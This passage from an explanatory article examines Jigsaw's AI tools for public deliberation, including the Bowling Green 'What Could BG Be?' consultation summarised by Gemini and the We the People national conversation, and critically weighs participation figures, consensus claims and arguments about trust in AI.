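The old mission concerned things that could be seen to grow or shrink, such as blocked websites. Agency is much vaguer, and almost any useful product could be said to increase it. Jigsaw's researchers appear to recognise the difficulty. Beth Goldberg, who now has Green's old job as head of research and development, presented a proposed measure of structural agency in a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute (2026). She and her colleagues, some of them at Harvard and the University of Southern California, argue that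 AI can help people immediately while making them dependent on it in the long run. They want developers to put users' long-term aspirations ahead of their short-term desires. The measure could prove awkward for Google, which sells many products that cater to short-term desires. It was still unpublished at the time of the talk.

### Current projects and outside posts

Jigsaw lists six projects on its website. Two of them, the Kentucky town hall and a national conversation for the 250th anniversary of American independence, use AI to help large groups discuss public questions. Two others are Outline, which now belongs to the foundation, and Perspective.

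The remaining two projects are older security work. Project Shield, which Google introduced in 2013, protects news, human rights and election websites from attackers who flood them with traffic until they stop responding. Visitors reach the site through Google's servers, which filter out hostile requests and can answer many genuine ones from stored copies. The other project promotes encryption in the basic systems of the web, so that outsiders can see less of what people do online. Neither has much to do with AI, and both would have fitted the old mission just as well. With Outline gone and Perspective about to close, though, most of Jigsaw's new work concerns public conversation.

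Green's outside posts partly follow the same change. Bloomberg CityLab's biography, which credits her with two decades in technology and so probably dates from about 2026, lists her as a senior adviser to MIT's Center for Constructive Communication. She also sits on the board of the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that fights antisemitism and has worked with Jigsaw on Redirect Method campaigns against white supremacists, and on the board of governors of the Global Trusted Tech Standard, an initiative of the Krach Institute at Purdue University. The Election Task Force's older biography also lists the Aspen Cybersecurity Group and the board of the Tory Burch Foundation. Bloomberg CityLab mentions neither, so she may have left them, or the newer biography may just be shorter.

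## AI tools for public deliberation

Perspective helped publishers manage arguments between readers. In 2024 Green's team began to ask whether Jigsaw could also help officials talk with the people they govern. She told TechStuff that many local governments struggled to start a conversation with residents, whereas publishers had more conversation than they could handle. She and her interviewer agreed that asking people for their views and then ignoring them was especially demoralising. Jigsaw therefore wanted a tool that would let officials show residents they had listened.

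Jigsaw tried the idea in Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green. Doug Gorman, the county's judge-executive (its elected head), had already started a long-term plan called BG 2050. According to the *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), more than 40 local leaders held a first workshop in summer 2023, and eight volunteer groups were later meeting monthly on subjects such as housing and public health. Innovation Engine, a local consulting firm, ran the process for the county. Jigsaw heard about the plan and offered to help.

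Green has often said that the area will double in size over the next twenty years. The plan forecasts slower growth, from about 150,000 people in the county at the end of 2025 to 233,000 in 2050, a rise of 55%. The mistake probably comes from a local slogan that the county will add "another City of Bowling Green".

### Fieldwork and publicity

Jigsaw started with interviews, as it had in its work on extremism. Its researchers spent time with people who avoided local politics, including elderly residents, students, recent migrants and people just out of prison. They took some of them to public meetings and watched what happened. One young man did not want to attend a planning hearing about a pub extension because he was not a lawyer, but when he went, he found no lawyers there. Two sisters who had recently arrived from Afghanistan did not know what civic participation meant.

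Green concluded that people stayed away because they thought that they lacked expertise or that nobody would listen. Many of them readily turned up for a church, a sports club or a refugee group. So the organisers let people answer anonymously, in their own words and from home.

With Jigsaw's help, local agencies and Innovation Engine publicised the project, called What Could BG Be?, in nine languages. County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* describes volunteers canvassing soup kitchens, flea markets, a basketball game and the queue at the vehicle licensing office. The county also took library iPads to areas with poor internet access. This outreach probably did more for turnout than the AI, which could summarise responses only after people had taken part.

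### From statements to a report

The conversation ran from 14 February to 17 March 2025 on Polis, a platform overseen by the non-profit Computational Democracy Project. Visitors answered one question about what they wanted for the area's future by typing short statements. They then voted on other people's statements but could not reply to one another. Green's favourite example is a proposal, which did not get much support, for a law requiring restaurants to put ketchup sachets in takeaway bags. Someone who preferred mustard could vote against it and propose mustard, but could not argue with the ketchup supporter.

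Sam Ford, co-founder of Innovation Engine, told StateScoop that success makes a consultation harder to use because there is more to read. Sensemaker is Jigsaw's tool for this problem. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* explains that the software repeatedly prompts Gemini, Google's large language model, to identify topics and subtopics and sort the statements into them. It then has Gemini summarise each subtopic using only the statements in it, and write an overview from those summaries. In Bowling Green, Sensemaker produced 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

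Sensemaker uses votes to find areas of agreement, so the project's claims of consensus do not depend on Gemini's judgement, but its written summaries do. In early testing, after a single post opposed sweets in kindergarten, Gemini wrote that the people of Bowling Green did not want cakes, chocolate or candy.

Jigsaw's remedy was grounding, which links each claim in a summary to the residents' statements it is based on. A reader who doubted the claim about sweets could click through to one post about kindergartens. Jigsaw also had people review the output on older data sets, and ran a small private trial in Bowling Green in which local partners looked for mistakes.

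Green said that with grounding "you actually don't have to trust the AI". This is mostly right about what a summary contains, but grounding is much less help in finding what Gemini has left out. A summary could omit an awkward minority view and still have an accurate citation for every sentence. To notice the omission, a reader would have to go through the rest of the statements, which Sensemaker was supposed to make unnecessary.

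Polygraph, a data visualisation studio working with Innovation Engine, ran Jigsaw's software on the results and built the public report. Jigsaw also supplied the fieldwork, Innovation Engine organised the conversation, and the county kept control of the decisions.

### How much agreement?

Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered* reports 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. Participants submitted 3,940 proposals. Green compares the turnout with the eight or nine people who, she says, came to an ordinary town hall, an increase of about a thousandfold. County News puts the usual attendance at the county's public meetings and hearings at "fewer than 200", so the increase could be as little as fortyfold. Both comparisons favor the website because it was open for a month, while a town hall lasts an evening. The turnout was still impressive, since Green's team had hoped for one or two thousand people.

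Her claim that the equivalent of one in ten residents took part is accurate only for the city, where the 2020 census counted about 72,000 people. But Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* explains that the organisers invited anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county. The number of participants was equivalent to about one in nineteen county residents.

Other accounts contain different mistakes. Albergotti (2025), in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*, gives the number of participants as 4,000, almost certainly confusing people with proposals. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, says residents submitted two thousand ideas, from which the AI identified 3,940 concepts, but that would mean nearly half the concepts did not come from residents.

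Green also calls the project the largest digital town hall in US history. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* describes it as "one of the largest", a more cautious claim. According to Lukensmeyer, tens of thousands of people joined the first phase of California's online consultation after the 2025 Los Angeles fires.

Green said that more than half the proposals had near-universal support, but she did not say what percentage counted as near-universal. The totals average about 131 votes per participant, or only 3% of the proposals, and about 263 votes per proposal. That would be a decent sample if the voters had been residents chosen at random, but they were volunteers.

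Canvassing must have widened the range of volunteers, but by how much is unknown. Lukensmeyer writes that participants "closely mirrored the community" but gives no figures, and Green acknowledged that the project had no data on their party registration. Anyone who distrusted Google or the county government had a reason to stay away.

The ban on replies prevents insults, but it also stops anyone from asking what a proposal would cost or who would lose by it. A resident can vote to protect farmland and then vote for cheaper housing without having to say where the houses should go. If both proposals won high agreement, officials would learn what people want but not what they would give up to get it. That is still useful to officials who otherwise hear mainly from opponents, and Green is right that opponents are the most likely to spend an evening at a town hall.

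The project's surveys are weaker evidence because they record impressions of a new project. Of the residents surveyed, 83% thought the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan, and 90% of the local leaders surveyed said they better understood what the community wanted. The leaders also estimated that the report had saved them an average of 28 days' work, but they had not done that work for comparison.

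### What officials did with the results

Green's main example of influence is the redevelopment of Bowling Green's riverfront. Earlier consultations had drawn few people, mostly opponents, but the online votes showed at least 75% in favour. In the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Gorman put support at over 80%. Green thought the leaders would now speed up the project.

The city had wanted the project for years, however, and began building the first of four phases in 2025, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *Riverfront Park work among tops on city agenda* (2026). Gorman told County News that the consultation had helped confirm existing plans, and that the feedback had led the county to explore an amphitheatre there. The amphitheatre is therefore better evidence than the park that the consultation influenced plans.

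The eight volunteer groups read the public's proposals, combined them with their own ideas and wrote recommendations. Innovation Engine merged these into nine priorities, which the BG 2050 leaders presented to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. The first on the list is a coordinated story for promoting the region. Others include housing, childcare, a larger convention centre and a place on Kentucky's bourbon trail.

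The plan gives no vote totals for its priorities, so residents cannot trace them back to the votes. This makes the human part of the process less well grounded than Gemini's report, whose sentences residents can trace to their neighbours' words.

The results may matter more in the county's next comprehensive plan, which will guide land use. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that staff and Innovation Engine have re-sorted the votes by the plan's categories and produced an index of agreement and disagreement. The commission scheduled face-to-face meetings and more surveys from August to the end of 2026, and expects to finish the plan by the end of 2027. At the meetings, residents can argue about particular places, which they could not do on Polis.

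### We the People

Jigsaw's next project, We the People, addressed the self-selection problem. It was a national conversation for America's 250th anniversary, run in partnership with the Napolitan Institute, a non-profit founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen. Power 107's *AI polling* reports that a recruitment firm found and paid the participants and balanced them by sex, age, race and political affiliation. They came from all 435 congressional districts and completed three rounds over about five weeks in September and October 2025.

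The first subject was freedom and equality. An AI chatbot asked participants for their views and let them talk at length. They also responded to one another's ideas and voted on propositions that AI drafted from all the conversations. The Napolitan Institute (2025) counted over 2,400 people, who spent 2,700 hours and produced 1.6 million words, an average of just over an hour and nearly 700 words each. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports over 2,500 participants. The difference may be due to people dropping out.

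Voting on AI-drafted propositions is a substantial change from Bowling Green, where residents voted on one another's words. A language model can nearly always write a sentence vague enough for most people to accept. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking tools* now includes a "simulated jury" that ranks draft propositions, apparently using AI in place of participants. If the ranking favours wide approval, it may filter out divisive propositions before any real person sees them.

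Green's favourite result is that the share of participants who said they felt heard by other Americans rose from 40% beforehand to 68% afterwards. She told Albergotti that no online service currently met the need to feel heard. An increase of 28 percentage points is large, but neither Green nor the Napolitan Institute has reported a comparison group or a later follow-up. People who had spent an hour in an ordinary discussion group, or talking to a patient human interviewer, might have changed just as much. Participants had also just been paid to give their opinions to a project about listening to Americans, so they may have been reluctant to say that nobody had listened. Asking them again three months later would have cost little and shown whether the feeling lasted.

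In April 2026 Rasmussen presented a declaration of 27 shared ideals drawn from the conversation, most of which had more than 80% agreement. One is that the law should apply equally to everyone. He argued that America was a "10-10-80 nation", with small groups on the left and right rejecting ideals that nearly everyone else shares. A woman in the audience asked how the same people would divide over gun control, immigration and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Rasmussen did not answer her question, replying instead that participants had been shocked by how much common ground they found. He also wrote in Townhall (2026) that the results broadly confirmed the main themes of his forthcoming book.

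The woman's question is hard to dismiss. Americans on both sides of the abortion debate can sincerely appeal to freedom, so agreeing on the word does little to settle it. The declaration is decent evidence that Americans still share a political vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that they are less divided than they appear.

### Has trust moved?

Green made a broader case for AI in a July 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay written with Gillian Tett, an anthropologist and *Financial Times* columnist who heads King's College, Cambridge. They explained their argument that month in Amanpour and Company's *AI and the Trust Revolution* (2025). They argue that trust has moved rather than vanished. People in small societies trusted those they knew. Larger societies needed trust in leaders and institutions, and the internet then added "distributed trust", which lets people get into a stranger's car because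 a platform vouches for the driver. Green thinks chatbots are starting another stage because they are private, personal and always available.

The writer Rachel Botsman had already told Time that trust, like energy, changes form and was shifting from institutions to "distributed trust". Green and Tett's own contribution is mainly about AI, which Tett says can act as a master, a mate, a mirror or a moderator. They are most interested in AI as a moderator, because it might help people trust one another rather than the machine.

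Green cites an experiment with DebunkBot, a chatbot built by researchers at MIT and elsewhere to discuss conspiracy theories with people who believe them. After two or three exchanges, participants' belief fell by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted for months. Green thinks it worked partly because people saw the chatbot as neutral. The result is good evidence that a chatbot can change minds, but it is also slightly alarming, because a chatbot with an agenda could persuade people by seeming neutral too.

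Her other example is closer to moderation. Academics supported by Jigsaw were studying whether a language model could explain one person's opinion in terms of another person's values, which Green compares to translating between languages. She gave no results, so in 2025 this was still only a promising idea.

Both women acknowledged dangers. Tett mentioned misinformation, the abuse of trust and the difficulty of discussing policy trade-offs amid so many voices. She also said that big technology companies had built systems that sent people down rabbit holes and made tribalism much worse. Green had called a similar claim a myth two years earlier, but she did not discuss it with Tett.

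A survey by the Collective Intelligence Project gives their argument some support. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that, among 1,052 people in 68 countries, 30% more trusted their chatbot than trusted their elected representative. But a single survey cannot show that trust moved from one to the other. People may never have trusted their representatives much, and relying on a chatbot for a recipe is very different from trusting a government with taxes.

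The security expert Bruce Schneier draws nearly the opposite lesson in the Belfer Center's *AI and Trust*. He distinguishes trust in friends from trust in strangers and services, and predicts that people will mistake AI services for friends and that the companies controlling those services will take advantage of the mistake. His warning applies most directly to Tett's "mate", but also to the moderator. If Gemini summarises a public debate, Google has some influence over how citizens see one another. Grounding and open code help limit that influence if someone checks them.

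### Adding up opinions

Critics of AI-assisted consultation also object that it adds up opinions without giving people a reason to accept the result. Fulay and co-authors (2026) argue that earlier systems focused on aggregation and consensus and neglected legitimacy. They built an AI interviewer that records participants' experiences, predicts their support for particular policies and lets other people hear the voices behind a decision. Someone who loses a vote may accept it more readily after hearing why a neighbour needed the other outcome. But the system also predicts opinions that people have not given, so they may not feel consulted.

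*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes a "trilemma" between broad participation, serious deliberation and political equality, in which improving one often weakens another. Bowling Green did very well on participation. We the People gave up some of that openness for a more balanced group. Neither asked participants to work through a hard choice together, so neither involved much deliberation in the strict sense.

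The Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability's *Citizens are not apathetic—they’re frustrated* recommends town halls with a representative group of constituents, a single issue, background reading and a neutral moderator. Researchers have tested this format in randomised trials. Lukensmeyer reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, chose twenty residents by lottery to recommend a use for a disputed stadium site. They spent thirty hours hearing from experts and advocates and debating among themselves, then proposed a mixture of uses that no interest group had suggested. Voters later backed the proposal.

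Residents spent a total of 600 hours in the Fort Collins assembly, less than a quarter of the total time participants spent on We the People. But each assembly member spent 30 hours on one piece of land, while each We the People participant spent about an hour on freedom and equality.
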